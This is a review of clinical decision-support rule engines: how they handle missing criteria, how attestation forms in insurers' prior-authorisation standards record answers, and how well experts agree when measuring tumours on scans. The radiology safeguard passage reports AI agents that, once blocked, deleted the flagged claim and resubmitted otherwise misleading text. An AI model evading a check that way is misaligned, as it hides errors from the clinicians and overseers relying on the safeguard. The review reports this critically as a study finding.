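VerClin's advantage over retrieval is less certain than it appears in the table. The researchers corrected VerClin's rules after studying its failures on the same benchmarks, and they describe the results as fitted performance. Without those corrections, it scored 69.5 on HealthBench Professional, about the same as retrieval. They also ran each system only once. Most importantly for confirming criteria, the benchmarks grade the final answer, so the scores do not measure how often the model labelled an unknown condition correctly.

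Semantic closure also can't produce a fact that is missing from the case. If nobody has measured the distance to the airways, the correct label is still unknown, and the published design has no step for asking a clinician.

### What to do with an unknown that remains

Suppose the tumour measures 3 cm and neither the software nor a model can find its distance from the airways. The engine could follow any of five policies:

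| Policy | What happens to this patient | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Assume the criterion is met | The software recommends the treatment | The tumour is too close and the patient comes to harm |
| Assume it is unmet | The software rules out the treatment | A suitable patient misses it |
| Abstain | The software gives no recommendation | The clinician has to decide without its help |
| Ask a model | A language model estimates or infers the distance | The answer is plausible but wrong |
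| Ask a person | A clinician measures the distance on the scan | The question takes time, and the answer may be careless |

Assumptions are the cheapest option and the easiest to overlook. The Wells study, for example, assumed a clinical judgement for all 202 patients. Whether an assumption is worse than a question depends on the harm from each kind of error and on how carefully people answer. As before, *p* is the share of tumours that clear the limit, and *s* and *f* are the chances of a yes when a tumour clears it and when it does not. Let *H* be the harm of treating a tumour that is too close, *D* the harm of denying treatment to a suitable patient, and *c* the cost of asking. The average cost per patient is then:

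- (1 − *p*)*H* if the engine assumes the criterion is met;
- *pD* if it assumes the criterion is unmet;
- *c* + *p*(1 − *s*)*D* + (1 − *p*)*fH* if it asks a clinician.

This example uses the earlier invented figures, *p* = 0.9 and *s* = 0.98, with *H* = 100, *D* = 20 and *c* = 1. Assuming the criterion is met gives an expected loss of 10 per patient, and assuming it is unmet gives 18. If clinicians wrongly accept 20% of the tumours that are too close, asking them gives an expected loss of about 3.4, the lowest of the three. If they wrongly accept 98%, asking gives about 11.2, which is worse than assuming the criterion is met without asking.

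### Defaults and model judgement in MedDEx

*More Reasoning Is Not Always Better* (Lu, Guo and colleagues, 2026) describes MedDEx, which also divides the work between a language model and a conventional program. The model reads the patient's record and fills in a fixed set of fields. The program runs the guideline on those fields, and the model writes the treatment plan.

The evidence for letting a program apply the rules is fairly strong, at least when the alternative is a small language model. In one test on lung cancer cases, a program and a language model received identical patient data and chose which guideline scenario applied. The program's choice matched the scenario inferred from the treating clinician's plan in 79.9% of cases, compared with 59.5% for the model using the best of several prompts. Leading models are much larger than those tested, so the gap may be narrower for them.

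The rules were much less effective with poor inputs. In another test, the researchers kept the rules but replaced the fixed fields with a free-text profile and the calculated cancer stage with the model's own staging. Agreement fell from 67.0% to 24.7%. Even the full system got the exact stage right in no more than 32% of cases with any model or language tested.

MedDEx handles missing information less carefully. The model can enter "unknown" for four items, including whether the tumour has a mutation that a targeted drug can treat. But the program checks the scenarios in order, and the last one for metastatic cancer, meant for tumours without such a mutation, requires only that the cancer has spread. Under the published rules, an untested patient with widespread disease and no earlier treatment would be assigned to that scenario, as if the test had been negative. The model that writes the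 plan receives the unknown status, but only after the program has chosen the guideline text.

Sometimes the program leaves several permitted outcomes, and the model chooses among them. Lu and colleagues say this is why MedDEx has only a small lead on MedGUIDE, a multiple-choice test based on guideline decision trees. With Qwen3-8B, MedDEx scored 69.7%, against 69.4% for the best alternative. On MEGA-CDP, which also scores the path through the guideline, its conclusions scored 96.3% against 83.7%. They did not evaluate a version that abstains when information is missing.

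### Systems that stop

*ClinGuard* (Wu, Nagori and colleagues, 2026) takes the opposite approach to VerClin's treatment of unknown exclusions. The system checks actions that an AI agent proposes, such as sending a patient's documents to a nursing facility, before the agent can carry them out. It can approve an action, return it for revision, veto it or escalate it to a person. It never approves an action because of unresolved uncertainty, and hospitals cannot switch off this rule, though they may adjust many of the system's thresholds. Unclear administrative questions go to a care navigator, and high-risk clinical ones go to a qualified clinician.

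It makes sense that VerClin and ClinGuard have different defaults, because VerClin selects guidance for an answer someone will read, while ClinGuard authorises changes to a patient's care. A hospital could reasonably use both defaults, so that when an exclusion is unknown, the software still shows a warning but holds back an order.

ClinGuard's rule protects patients only if the software recognises that something is unknown. In one of ClinGuard's example definitions, a patient's circulation counts as unstable if average blood pressure stays below 65 mmHg for more than 15 minutes, a drug to raise blood pressure is running, or blood lactate is at least 4 mmol/L. The result is unknown, and goes to the senior doctor, only if data on both blood pressure and the drug are missing.

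For a patient with normal blood pressure, no such drug and no lactate result, three-valued logic evaluates "false OR false OR unknown" as unknown, because a high lactate would make the patient unstable. Under ClinGuard's definition, the result is not unknown, so a missing lactate has the same effect as a normal one. That may be sensible, since doctors do not measure lactate in every patient and the strict version would escalate a great many cases. But it is an assumption built into the definition, and the ban on approving uncertain cases does not catch it. Wu and colleagues require developers to test each definition on cases where it must abstain, and a case with no lactate result would reveal the assumption.

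The researchers tested ClinGuard only on stored records. It approved none of the 674 proposed transactions in the main test, partly because the records lacked screening forms, insurance details and contact details that its rules require. ClinGuard never broke the safety rule, but neither would a program that rejected everything. The test therefore cannot show whether ClinGuard approves sound proposals. In a hospital, every one of those transactions would have needed a person's attention.

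In a second, more informative test, the researchers planted five kinds of fault in proposals, such as an invented policy number or an out-of-date copy of the patient's data. ClinGuard caught 91.1% of 1,000 faults in synthetic records and 87.4% of 500 in real hospital records. Most of the undetected faults involved missing prerequisites, which were hard to score because the unaltered proposals already lacked a required form. The faults came from ClinGuard's own list of checks, so the test shows that the checks work but not how many real errors they would cover.

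Other systems accept abstention as a valid output. *A Governance and Evaluation Framework for Deterministic, Rule-Based Clinical Decision Support* (Gárate, Chausa and colleagues, 2026) proposes software for choosing an antibiotic before the laboratory has identified the infection. The software either recommends a class of antibiotic or abstains, and it gives no ranking or confidence score. Each abstention has one of five reasons: missing inputs, a risk the rules cannot assess, conflicting signals, an explicit exclusion, or remaining ambiguity.

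A stated reason helps the clinician decide what to do next. "Missing inputs" suggests finding a value, while "explicit exclusion" means that entering more data will not help. However, the framework checks whether the inputs are complete before it applies the clinical rules. If the lung rule worked that way, the software could abstain for the patient with the 6 cm tumour because the distance was missing, even though the size alone was enough to decide the criterion.

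Gárate and colleagues propose evaluating such software on a fixed set of invented cases, each with an expected recommendation or abstention. The method credits correct abstentions and penalises a system that always abstains. The paper reports no results, so there is no evidence yet of how often the software would abstain or how clinicians, who must still decide when a patient needs an antibiotic immediately, would respond.

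A rule engine may also have the data it needs but no check to apply to them. In *Safeguarding Agentic AI in Radiology Workflows*, Eminovic, Schmidt and colleagues (2026) tested a safeguard for AI agents that write radiology documents. An agent might make a claim about status, such as that an examination has taken place or that someone has told the treating doctor about an urgent finding. The safeguard had 11 rules, and one of its defaults was to reject any such claim for which the developers had not defined a check.

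Six agents worked through 91 simulated cases under three levels of protection. With only basic permissions, 19.4% of attempts contained a serious error. With the rules added, the rate was 16.7%, a difference that could be due to chance. Adding a language model as a second checker lowered it to 13.2%.

The safeguard with rules alone blocked 196 actions, of which 125 would have been correct. The default rejection accounted for 63 of these 125 false alarms, most of which were statements that a task was complete. The false alarms did not noticeably reduce the agents' success, because an agent could read the reason for a block and try again. But they would have taken up the time of a clinician who had to review each one.

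Blocking an action also did not guarantee a correct record. Among attempts with at least one justified block, at either level of safeguard, 24% still ended with a serious error. In some, the agent deleted the claim that had triggered the block and resubmitted the rest of the misleading text. Similarly, some clinicians in the Medicare imaging project learned which box to check to get the scan. A refusal shows a person or program what to change to get approval, but that change may not correct the error.

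### How many patients would trigger a question

Asking a person is often the safest policy for a single patient, but a rule with many criteria can generate many questions. Suppose a rule has ten criteria and each is undecided in 5% of patients, independently of the others. The chance that all ten are decided is 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%, so about 40% of patients would trigger at least one question. A clinic that checked 1,000 patients would have to answer about 500 questions.

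The engine can avoid many requests for human confirmation by asking only when the answer could change the result. Suppose all ten criteria must be met, and each is met in 85% of patients, unmet in 10% and undecided in 5%. A question is useful only if no criterion is unmet and at least one is undecided. The chance of that is 0.90¹⁰ − 0.85¹⁰, or about 15%. The saving is large because most patients fail at least one criterion. If each criterion were unmet in only 1% of patients and still undecided in 5%, about 37% of patients would trigger a question.

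Even selective questioning can produce more questions than people could answer. Fan and colleagues abandoned a run of a later version of VerClin on HealthBench Hard because it would have needed roughly 36,000 additional judgements from the model, about 36 per case. VerClin compares each case with a whole collection of guidelines, so a single rule would need far fewer. But a hospital that runs many rules on every patient could not send that many questions to its doctors.

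In real records, the gaps are neither independent nor evenly spread. A patient who has just arrived from another hospital may lack most of the values. With this kind of clustering, fewer patients would trigger questions than if the gaps were independent, but some would trigger many. One poorly recorded item can account for most of the questions. If one criterion is undecided in 30% of patients and the other nine in 1% each, about 36% of patients have at least one undecided criterion. Recording that item as reliably as the rest would reduce the figure to about 10%.

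## How an attestation step is built and recorded

Before an engine can present an undecided criterion to a clinician, its developers have to choose the wording of the question, the possible answers and what the software will store. The most explicit public design for this comes from American health insurance. *Documentation Templates and Rules*, a standard from HL7's Da Vinci project, specifies how hospital software fills in the forms that insurers require before they agree to pay for a treatment.

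### Insurers' forms and their deadlines

Prior authorisation is an insurer's approval of a treatment before the patient receives it. Rules from CMS, the federal agency that runs Medicare, will soon require many US insurers to handle these requests electronically. The rules cover privately run Medicare plans, Medicaid and children's insurance programmes, and plans sold on the federal insurance exchanges.

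| Date | What takes effect | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January 2026 | Insurers must decide faster and give detailed reasons for refusals | In force |
| 1 October 2026 | Version 2.2.0 of the Da Vinci standard replaces the version the government had adopted | In force |
| 1 January 2027 | Insurers must offer electronic prior authorisation | Final |
| 2027 | Hospitals can earn a bonus under a Medicare measure of electronic prior authorisation | Final |
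| 1 October 2027 | Insurers must follow the Da Vinci standard itself | Proposed |
| 2028 | The hospital measure becomes mandatory | Final |

CMS (2024) set the two January dates, and the exact 2027 date varies by type of insurer. The hospital dates come from CMS's *FY 2027 Hospital Inpatient Prospective Payment System* (2026). ONC (2026) announced the adoption of version 2.2.0, but adoption alone does not require insurers to use it. CMS (2026) described such guides as "currently recommended" when it proposed to require them. AHIMA, an association of health records professionals, gives October 2027 as the proposed date.

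Accounts differ on whether the rules now extend to drugs. The American Hospital Association reports that CMS has finalised an extension to drugs covered under a patient's medical benefit. *CMS-0062 Proposals in the FY2027 CMS IPPS Final Rule* (2026), from WEDI, an industry group for electronic health data, lists only updated technical standards as final.

Few organisations are ready for the electronic prior authorization deadline, so most clinicians have probably never used a form built in the way described below. TechTarget's *Few payers are ready for looming electronic prior authorization deadline* (2026) reports on a WEDI survey in which one in ten insurers was fully prepared and 17% had not started. Fewer than a tenth of healthcare providers had finished their side, which the 2024 rule does not require them to build. Pennic (2026), in *ONC and CMS Launch 10-to-12-Week ePA Testing Sprints*,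 describes a federal programme for testing the Da Vinci standards before the deadline.

### From the order to the finished form

Suppose an insurer uses the three-criterion lung rule, and a doctor orders stereotactic radiotherapy for a patient with a 3.2 cm tumour. The process runs as follows:

1. The hospital's software sends the order and the patient's insurance details to the insurer's server.
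2. The server returns the form, the CQL for filling it in, any lists of permitted codes, and a draft response. The insurer may already have entered some answers from its own data, such as past claims.
3. The hospital's software runs the CQL on the record before it displays the form. It finds the biopsy code and the tumour size and enters both. The search for the distance to the airways returns null, so that box stays empty.
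4. The user fills in the empty box and can change the other answers.
5. The software flags any answer that breaks the form's rules, such as a missing mandatory answer. Once the form is valid, the user marks it as complete.
6. The software saves the form in the patient's record. The hospital can send it to the insurer with the request or keep it in case of an audit.

An empty box does not show whether the distance is missing from the record or is in a report that the CQL does not search. HL7 also warns form designers that data may seem absent because the hospital has restricted access to them.

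A filled box can be just as hard to interpret. Hospital software may replace the CQL with another method whose answers are at least as complete and accurate overall. That would allow a language model that reads clinic notes. The form would mark the model's answer the same way as a value copied from a laboratory result, although the two need different amounts of checking.

The steps above describe a standard form, in which the insurer sends all the questions and logic at once. In an adaptive form, the insurer's server keeps the logic and chooses the next questions after each set of answers. An adaptive form can also end in approval. If the answers satisfy the insurer's rules, the last question is whether the user wants the authorisation number. HL7 expects most responses after the first to take no more than a second, so a yes to an attestation question could lead to approval before anyone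 at the insurer has looked at the evidence. If an unrequested approval arrives, the hospital's software must let the clinician flag it as invalid, for example because it rests on incorrect information.

### Attesting that information exists, or that a criterion is met

In the first release of the standard, if the CQL found nothing, the user could press a button to attest that the answer was somewhere in the patient's record, without giving its value or location. HL7 intended this to save users from retyping information already in the notes. The software stored the user's name with the code for "known present" from SNOMED CT, a standard medical vocabulary.

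HL7 illustrated the mechanism with the question "What is the patient's age?" The form could hold three different answers:

| How the answer arose | Stored answer | Stored author |
|---|---|---|
| The CQL found the age | 65 years | None |
| The user typed the age | 65 years | The user |
| The user attested that the age was in the record | Known present | The user |

The entry "known present" means only that the record contains a value, so software cannot use it to apply an age limit. In the lung example, the entry would mean that the record contains a distance, whether the tumour is 1 cm or 4 cm from the airways, so the criterion would stay undecided. HL7 advised users to attach evidence, so a reviewer at the insurer could look up the figure. The button saved the clinician some typing, but someone else still had to find and interpret the number.

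HL7 later dropped this approach. Its change log for release 2.0.0 lists "attestation concern" and "Provider Attestation guidance needs fixing" among the issues it settled, without giving the reasons. In version 2.2.0, the insurer writes an ordinary yes/no or multiple-choice question, and the text of the question states what the clinician attests. The statement may be that certain documentation exists, that the patient has a certain condition, or that someone has completed a certain action. For the lung rule, an insurer could write any of these:

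- "The record contains a measurement of the distance from the tumour to the airways."
- "The tumour lies more than 2 cm from the airways."
- "I have measured the distance from the tumour to the airways on the current CT scan."

Only the second statement is the criterion. If the tumour lies 1.4 cm from a bronchus and the doctor has measured and recorded the distance, a doctor who answers truthfully will say yes, no and yes. An insurer that counted a yes to the first or third statement as meeting the criterion would then approve a patient who fails it.

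HL7 encourages insurers to accept an attestation instead of data when that is enough for their purposes. Insurers may also require a signature on an answer, which HL7 compares to initialling it. The standard defines how software requests and stores signatures but leaves checking them to others.

### What the origin codes record

Version 2.2.0 attaches a code to each answer to show where it came from. HL7 defines four:

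| Code | Meaning | Named author | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| auto-client | The hospital's software filled in the answer | Prohibited | Tumour size, from the record |
| auto-server | The insurer's server filled in the answer | Prohibited | A past operation, from a claim |
| override | A person changed a prefilled answer | Required | Size corrected from 5.4 to 4.5 cm |
| manual | A person entered the answer | Required | Distance to the airways, typed into an empty box |

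Unlike an override of a warning, HL7's "override" code does not imply that the clinician went against advice. An earlier version of the standard used one ["auto" code](HL7) for all prefilled answers.

HL7's definition requires an author for answers with either human code and prohibits one for answers with either automatic code. Users must be able to review prefilled answers, but HL7 states that review is "NOT a requirement". A prefilled answer keeps its automatic code if nobody changes it.

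The form doesn't record a name when a doctor accepts a prefilled answer, which adds to the usual problem with such answers. If the software enters a distance of 2.6 cm and a doctor measures 2.4 cm and corrects it, the form records the doctor's name. If the doctor also measures 2.6 cm and keeps the answer, the form looks the same as if the doctor had accepted it without opening the scan.

A hospital cannot work out how often prefilled answers are wrong just by counting corrections. Let *e* be the share of prefilled answers that are wrong, and *d* the share of those errors that clinicians notice and correct. If clinicians never change a correct answer, the share of answers with the override code is *ed*. Suppose a hospital finds 40 overrides among 1,000 prefilled answers. The software may have made 40 errors, all of which clinicians caught, or 200 errors, of which they caught 40 and missed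 160. The codes would be the same in both cases, so the hospital would have to check a sample of unchanged answers against the scans.

The software can also record an override when the doctor never rejected an automatic answer. If a user reopens an unfinished form, the software should rerun the CQL. It may replace automatic answers but has to keep human ones. Suppose a doctor typed 2.6 cm into an empty box in March, and a new report in April gives 1.7 cm in a format the CQL can read. When the form is reopened, the software keeps 2.6 and changes its code from manual to override. A reader at the insurer could reasonably conclude that the doctor saw 1.7 and rejected it, although the doctor may not know the new report exists.

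Optional review makes sense for many answers, since doctors would gain little from confirming every patient's date of birth and the standard is meant to reduce paperwork. But review is also optional for a distance on a scan. An insurer that wants a name beside a prefilled distance can require a signature on that answer or add a separate attestation question with an empty box. Either would show who accepted responsibility for the figure, but a person can sign without opening the scan.

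### Attestation in a sepsis measure

SEP-1, a US quality measure for hospital sepsis care, uses clinicians' statements for a different purpose. Sepsis is a life-threatening reaction to infection, and in septic shock the circulation begins to fail. Doctors give fluids, then need to check whether enough blood is reaching the tissues. The National Quality Forum's 2017 *Measure Worksheet 0500* requires this reassessment within six hours if blood pressure stays low after fluids or the first lactate result was at least 4 mmol/L.

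Staff meet the measure by documenting that the reassessment took place. A hospital training handout, *Repeat Volume Status and Tissue Perfusion Assessment* (2023), lists possible components such as peripheral pulses, skin colour and urine output, and states that staff do not have to record a specific urine volume. A doctor can therefore get credit for checking urine output without recording whether the patient produced a normal amount or almost none. Measure specifications change, so a hospital designing a form today would need the version in force for its patients.

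The stored data are equally sparse. Epic's *SEP1_AUTOPOP_RE_ASMT* describes a table in the company's health record software that holds a note ID and a yes or no for whether a clinician documented the reassessment. Another Epic table, *CMS_SEP1_ABSTN*, holds the earliest time of that documentation, which may be later than the examination.

A yes/no entry suits a measure that checks whether hospitals carried out a step in care, because the doctor at the bedside has already acted on the findings and the measure does not use them to choose a treatment. The lung rule does use the finding to choose a treatment, so a record that someone had assessed the distance would not be enough. Epic's table has one advantage over the Da Vinci origin codes because its note ID gives a reviewer a note to check. The code auto-client identifies the system that supplied an answer but not the document behind it.

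### Six choices in every design

The insurer's form and the sepsis measure serve different purposes, but their designers had to decide the same six things: the exact wording, who may answer, what evidence that person sees, whether "cannot tell" is an option, when the answer expires, and what the software logs.

The wording has to make clear how to answer in borderline cases, such as a distance of exactly 2 cm. It also matters which answer counts as a pass. On the checklist for protocol 0915, the passing answer is "no", so someone who ticks "yes" all the way down the page will not pass the patient by accident, but someone who misreads the question might exclude a suitable patient.

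Deciding who may answer partly means dividing the work between clinicians and other staff. HL7 requires insurers either to put clinical and administrative questions on separate forms or, as far as possible, to place the clinical questions first, with a message marking where the clinician can stop and leave the rest to other staff. The software can also store the professional role of the person who answers. A clerk can safely copy a distance from a report, but judging the distance on a scan requires training, so the hospital has to decide which of these tasks the question involves. If two people edit the same answer, the origin data identify only the last editor.

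Evidence can help the person answering or the person who later reviews the answer. An attached radiology report helps the insurer's reviewer, but it doesn't help a doctor who attaches it without reading it. A Da Vinci form can also link to a document, which could be a PDF with a diagram showing which airways count. The current scan is even more useful, and a link that opens it beside the question would save the doctor from searching for it.

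A yes/no question does not let a doctor record that they looked and could not decide. Insurers can make an answer mandatory, and an adaptive form does not move on until the current answers are valid. The doctor can save the form and come back later, but can only finish it by answering yes or no. Adding a "cannot tell" option allows the engine to keep the criterion undecided, as its logic requires. An empty box is a poor substitute because it could also mean that nobody has tried to answer. Busy clinicians may choose "cannot tell" to avoid work, so it makes sense to ask them for a reason.

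Answers have to expire as well as forms. The Da Vinci standard lets insurers set a period during which a form is valid, and users must start again if a form expires before they finish it. HL7 also bars software from reusing old completed forms to fill in new ones, because the clinical information may be out of date. Neither rule covers the doctor who typed 2.6 cm in March and reopened the form in April, because the form was still valid. An answer about a tumour's position should lapse when a newer scan arrives. SEP-1 ties its answer to a clinical event through the six-hour limit after the onset of shock.

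Reviewers can check only what the log records. A stored "yes" means little without the question, and HL7 requires each completed form to identify the questionnaire it answers. The origin data add the answer's source and, if a person gave it, the author. They have no standard field for the scan the doctor consulted or the prefilled value the doctor replaced. A hospital that wants to study its own confirmations would need to store both, and it would help to record whether the user opened the scan. An answer given without opening the scan is worth reviewing, although opening it does not prove that the user read it carefully.

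### Two questions for the lung rule

A poor attestation question for the third criterion might look like this:

> Tumour location is appropriate for stereotactic radiotherapy.
>
> ☑ Yes  ☐ No

A better version asks for the measurement and ties it to a particular scan:

> Chest CT, 3 March 2026 (open scan)
>
> Measure the shortest distance, in any direction, from the edge of the tumour to the airways marked in the attached diagram.
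>
> Shortest distance: ____ cm  Nearest airway: ____
>
> ☐ I measured this distance on the scan named above.
>
> ☐ I cannot tell from this scan, because: ____

| Choice | Poor question | Better question |
|---|---|---|
| Wording | "Appropriate" has no definition | Defines the measurement and the airways |
| Who may answer | Anyone with access to the form | A doctor trained to read the scan |
| Evidence shown | None | The current scan and a diagram |
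| "Cannot tell" | Unavailable | Available, with a reason |
| Expiry | None | Lapses when a newer chest CT arrives or the scan passes a set age |
| Log | "Yes" | Distance, airway, scan, author, role and time |

The poor question requires the doctor to know the rule, apply it and report only the conclusion. Its answer is also prefilled as yes, so the criterion passes if the doctor does nothing. In the better version, the doctor enters a measurement and attests to having made it, and the engine compares the number with the 2 cm limit. If the doctor enters 1.4 cm, the criterion is unmet even though the attestation is true. The doctor also names the nearest airway, so that a colleague repeating the measurement knows where to start.

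Some insurers will accept only a yes/no answer, and some clinics will not have time for the longer version. A reasonable short form would be "On the chest CT of 3 March 2026, every part of the tumour is more than 2 cm from the airways marked in the diagram", with the answers yes, no and cannot tell. This omits the number but keeps the definition and the scan.

The Da Vinci standard already supports most of the better question. The distance would be a numerical question with no CQL behind it, so a typed answer would be recorded with the manual code and the doctor's name. The diagram could be a linked PDF, and the insurer could require a signature on the attestation. The hospital itself would have to add the link to the scan, the expiry rule and the fuller log. None of this guarantees a careful reading or an accurate answer, even if the form records what clinicians enter well.

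## Anatomical boundaries that need an expert to read the scan

To fill in a box labelled "shortest distance", a doctor must first decide where the tumour ends and where the airway begins on the scan. Two careful doctors may draw those edges in slightly different places. For most tumours this makes no difference to the lung radiotherapy rule, but near the 2 cm limit a few millimetres can change the result.

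### Measuring the 2 cm gap

The measurement takes five steps, each of which involves a choice:

1. Choose the scan. An older scan may show a smaller tumour. An ordinary CT scan also catches the chest at one moment of breathing, whereas four-dimensional CT (4D-CT) shows how the tumour moves. Roesch, Panje and colleagues (2016), in *SBRT for centrally localized NSCLC*, surveyed 26 centres in Germany and Switzerland, of which 18 used 4D-CT as standard for planning.
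2. Outline the tumour. The doctor decides whether a hazy rim or a strand of tissue at the edge is part of it.
3. Outline the airways. In trial 0236, these were the last 2 cm of the windpipe, the point where it divides, the main bronchi, and the bronchi to each lobe as far as their first branching.
4. Measure the shortest gap. The closest points may lie on different slices of the scan, so a ruler laid across one slice can overstate the distance.
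5. Allow for breathing. The doctor decides whether the limit applies to the tumour's average position or to its closest approach.

The rule requires a gap of more than 2 cm between the tumour and the airway, but doctors can make different, defensible choices when measuring it. Suppose one doctor measures 2.3 cm on an ordinary scan. A colleague includes a 2 mm strand at the tumour's edge and gets 2.1 cm. If she also draws the airway along the outside of its 1 mm wall, the gap is 2.0 cm, which fails the rule. If she then allows for breathing that brings the tumour 3 mm closer, the gap is 1.7 cm.

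Differences of this size are realistic. *Target volume delineation and margins in the management of lung cancers* cites a study in which the largest outline of a small lung tumour had 1.6 times the volume of the smallest, even though the doctors followed a standard protocol. For a round tumour, that is the difference between outlines 2.5 cm and 2.9 cm across. The edge of the larger outline is about 2 mm closer to the airway, enough to reduce a measured distance of 2.1 cm to 1.9 cm.

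Doctors also have to agree on which structures the 2 cm limit applies to. Besides the trial 0236 definition, Roesch and colleagues cite one from an international lung cancer association, which also applies the limit to the oesophagus, heart, major vessels and spinal cord. One of their nine example patients had a tumour 1.9 cm from the main bronchus but next to the right lower bronchus. The tumour is only 0.1 cm inside the limit if doctors measure from the main bronchi alone, but the distance is probably close to zero if they include the bronchi to the lobes.

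The edge where the measurement starts can also vary. *Cardiac Dose and Survival Outcomes Following Stereotactic Body Radiation Therapy* measures the 2 cm from the visible tumour, but determines contact with the membranes around the heart from the planning target volume, which adds a safety margin to the tumour. A doctor who used that larger outline for the 2 cm test would measure a shorter distance.

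The centres' decisions did not change sharply at 2 cm. Of the 25 centres that answered, 22 would have offered stereotactic radiotherapy to the patient at 1.9 cm, and 22 would have offered it to another patient at 2.2 cm. For both patients, the most common choice was eight sessions, which spreads the dose over more sessions than the three used in trial 0236. A rule engine with a single cut-off at 2 cm would give these two patients opposite results.

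### Separating what software can check from what it cannot

Fernandes and colleagues' 2018 proposal for a radiotherapy rule engine sorts its checks into five classes: preconditions, naming conventions, regions and organs, doses, and the quality of the finished plan. For regions and organs, it separates rules from recommendations. Software can verify the rules, for example that an outline of a certain organ exists, has a minimum volume, or has the right relationship to another structure. The recommendations, such as those on a region's anatomical location and extent, need "active intelligence" to verify.

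For the lung rule, software can do the measuring, but the outlining needs an expert. Once both outlines exist, software can calculate the shortest three-dimensional gap between them, but it cannot determine from the geometry alone whether they are in the right place. An outline drawn around part of the liver and labelled "heart" passes both checks because it exists and is large enough.

A hospital could therefore have the doctor approve two outlines instead of typing a distance, and leave the measuring to the software. The doctor would then attest to the part that requires judgement, and a colleague could later see the outlines the doctor had approved.

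### What automatic outlining can do

Since 2018, image software has automated part of the work that needed active intelligence, though how much depends on the structure. In *Next-Generation Segmentation in Radiotherapy*, Buchner, Osuala and colleagues (2026) distinguish three kinds of structure to outline. Healthy organs are visible and have fairly clear edges. The gross tumour volume is the visible tumour, and its edges are often ambiguous. The clinical target volume also includes tissue that may contain cancer too small to see, so doctors have to infer its extent from the tumour's stage, the paths of lymph drainage, earlier surgery and written guidelines.

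Researchers usually score an outline with the Dice coefficient, which is twice the volume that two outlines share, divided by the sum of their volumes. Scores range from 0 for no overlap to 1 for identical outlines.

Software outlines organs well and can also check organ outlines. Buchner and colleagues report an average Dice score of 0.943 for TotalSegmentator, a program that outlines 104 structures on CT. *Geometric and dosimetric evaluation of a commercial AI auto‐contouring tool* reports that the tool's organ outlines differ from experts' outlines about as much as experts' outlines differ from each other. In *Quality assurance of organs-at-risk delineation in radiotherapy*, Zhao, Yuan and colleagues (2024) describe a program that flags poor outlines of five structures in the chest, with a balanced accuracy (the average of its success rates on good and poor outlines) of 0.96 to 0.99. Their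 study did not include tumours.

Lung tumours are harder to outline. Buchner and colleagues describe a test on 93 radiotherapy patients in which VoxTell, a general model that outlines whatever a text prompt describes, had a Dice score of 0.61. A model trained specifically for the task scored 0.69, a difference that could be due to chance. For a round tumour 3 cm across, shifting the outline sideways by 2 mm lowers the Dice score to 0.90, and shifting it by about 6 mm lowers the score to 0.69. Real errors are not pure shifts, and an average may include some complete misses, but a model with these scores cannot distinguish a gap of 1.9 cm from one of 2.1 cm, as the 2 cm limit requires.

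For target regions defined by guidelines, the main gap is in applying the written definition to a scan. According to Buchner and colleagues, nobody has yet shown that a model can outline a region, such as a particular group of lymph nodes, from a guideline's description. In their tests, VoxTell outlined brain tumours precisely but did not follow an instruction to add a margin.

*From Vision to Context* (Kombat, Grimbergen and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 13 studies of models that receive a prompt as well as the image. Facts about the patient can help a great deal. At one outside hospital, a breast cancer model given only the image scored 0.44, while a version that also received details such as the cancer's stage and the type of surgery scored 0.84. The evidence for guideline text is weaker. In a study of 32 patients with cervical cancer, adding guideline instructions changed the score for the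 target from 0.79 to 0.80, which could easily be chance.

The highest score in the review, 0.93, came from a rectal cancer model whose prompt listed the subregions the target had to include, so part of the guideline had already been applied before the model started. All 13 studies used past cases, and none examined how errors in the outlines would affect the radiation dose.

Software may still reduce the number of scans that need a careful measurement. Buchner and colleagues describe a prostate cancer program that draws a 95% confidence band around the target's edge. A similar program for lung tumours could give the engine a smallest and a largest plausible gap. The engine would then request a reading only when the 2 cm limit fell between them. A hospital would first have to check that the band contains the true edge as often as it should.

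### How well experts agree

Experts can agree very closely. In *BAT-RM* (Ahmed, Sanjid and colleagues, 2026), seven oncologists from three hospitals in Bangladesh independently outlined the same 100 cervical cancer cases. Agreement between pairs of oncologists averaged 0.961 on the Jaccard index, which divides the volume two outlines share by the total volume they cover. This is equivalent to a Dice score of 0.98.

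That average covers the body surface, bladder, small bowel, rectum, tops of the thigh bones, visible tumour and clinical target. High scores on structures with obvious edges can hide disagreement about the tumour. If all seven counted equally, for example, six scores of 0.98 and a tumour score of 0.85 would also average 0.961. In a separate test in the same project, junior oncologists working without software scored only 0.899.

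Agreement was much lower in *Interobserver variability in target volume delineation in definitive radiotherapy*, a study of oesophageal cancer at 16 Chinese centres. Clinicians outlined three cases in their usual way, and ten of them repeated the task with a written protocol. They agreed well on the main tumour, but the Dice score for affected lymph nodes was as low as 0.37. With the protocol, the lowest score rose to 0.64.

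In *Inter-observer variability in radiotherapy contouring with the use of autocontouring software*, Darby, Kilgour and colleagues (2026) reviewed 25 studies and found that experts' outlines also vary less when they edit a shared automatic outline, though the benefit was limited in complex anatomy. Some of the improvement may come from starting with the same outline, so it does not prove that the edited outlines are more accurate.

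Pancreatic cancer is a closer parallel to the 2 cm limit because its guidelines also apply a numerical threshold to a scan. Whether surgeons can remove a tumour depends partly on how far it wraps around nearby blood vessels, and for some arteries the threshold is half the circumference, or 180°. *Consensus in determining the resectability of locally progressed pancreatic ductal adenocarcinoma* (Wittel, Lubgan and colleagues, 2019) reports how five expert surgeons, one of whom worked with a hospital team, judged scans of 200 trial patients.

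They measured agreement with kappa, which corrects for chance. If *P*ₒ is the observed agreement and *P*ₑ is the agreement expected by chance, kappa is (*P*ₒ − *P*ₑ) / (1 − *P*ₑ). A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance.

| Vessel | Kappa for any contact | Kappa with the 180° threshold |
|---|---|---|
| Coeliac trunk (artery) | 0.708 | 0.526 |
| Common hepatic artery | 0.639 | 0.445 |
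| Superior mesenteric artery | 0.623 | 0.477 |
| Portal vein | 0.256 | 0.285 |
| Superior mesenteric vein | 0.336 | 0.265 |

For the three arteries, adding the 180° threshold lowered agreement. All five surgeons agreed about contact with the coeliac trunk in 66.5% of patients, but in only 44% when they also had to judge whether the contact was above or below 180°. Agreement on the two veins was low with or without the threshold. The surgeons knew what each patient's own hospital had concluded, which may have made their answers more alike.

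The surgeons also differed on the overall verdict, with one considering complete removal impossible in 72% of patients and another in 91%. Wittel and colleagues then applied an international definition to each surgeon's findings about the vessels, and the resulting category matched that surgeon's verdict in only 73% to 83% of cases. In about one case in five, a rule engine using a surgeon's findings would therefore produce a different verdict from that surgeon's. The surgeon may have considered something the definition omits, or applied the definition inconsistently.

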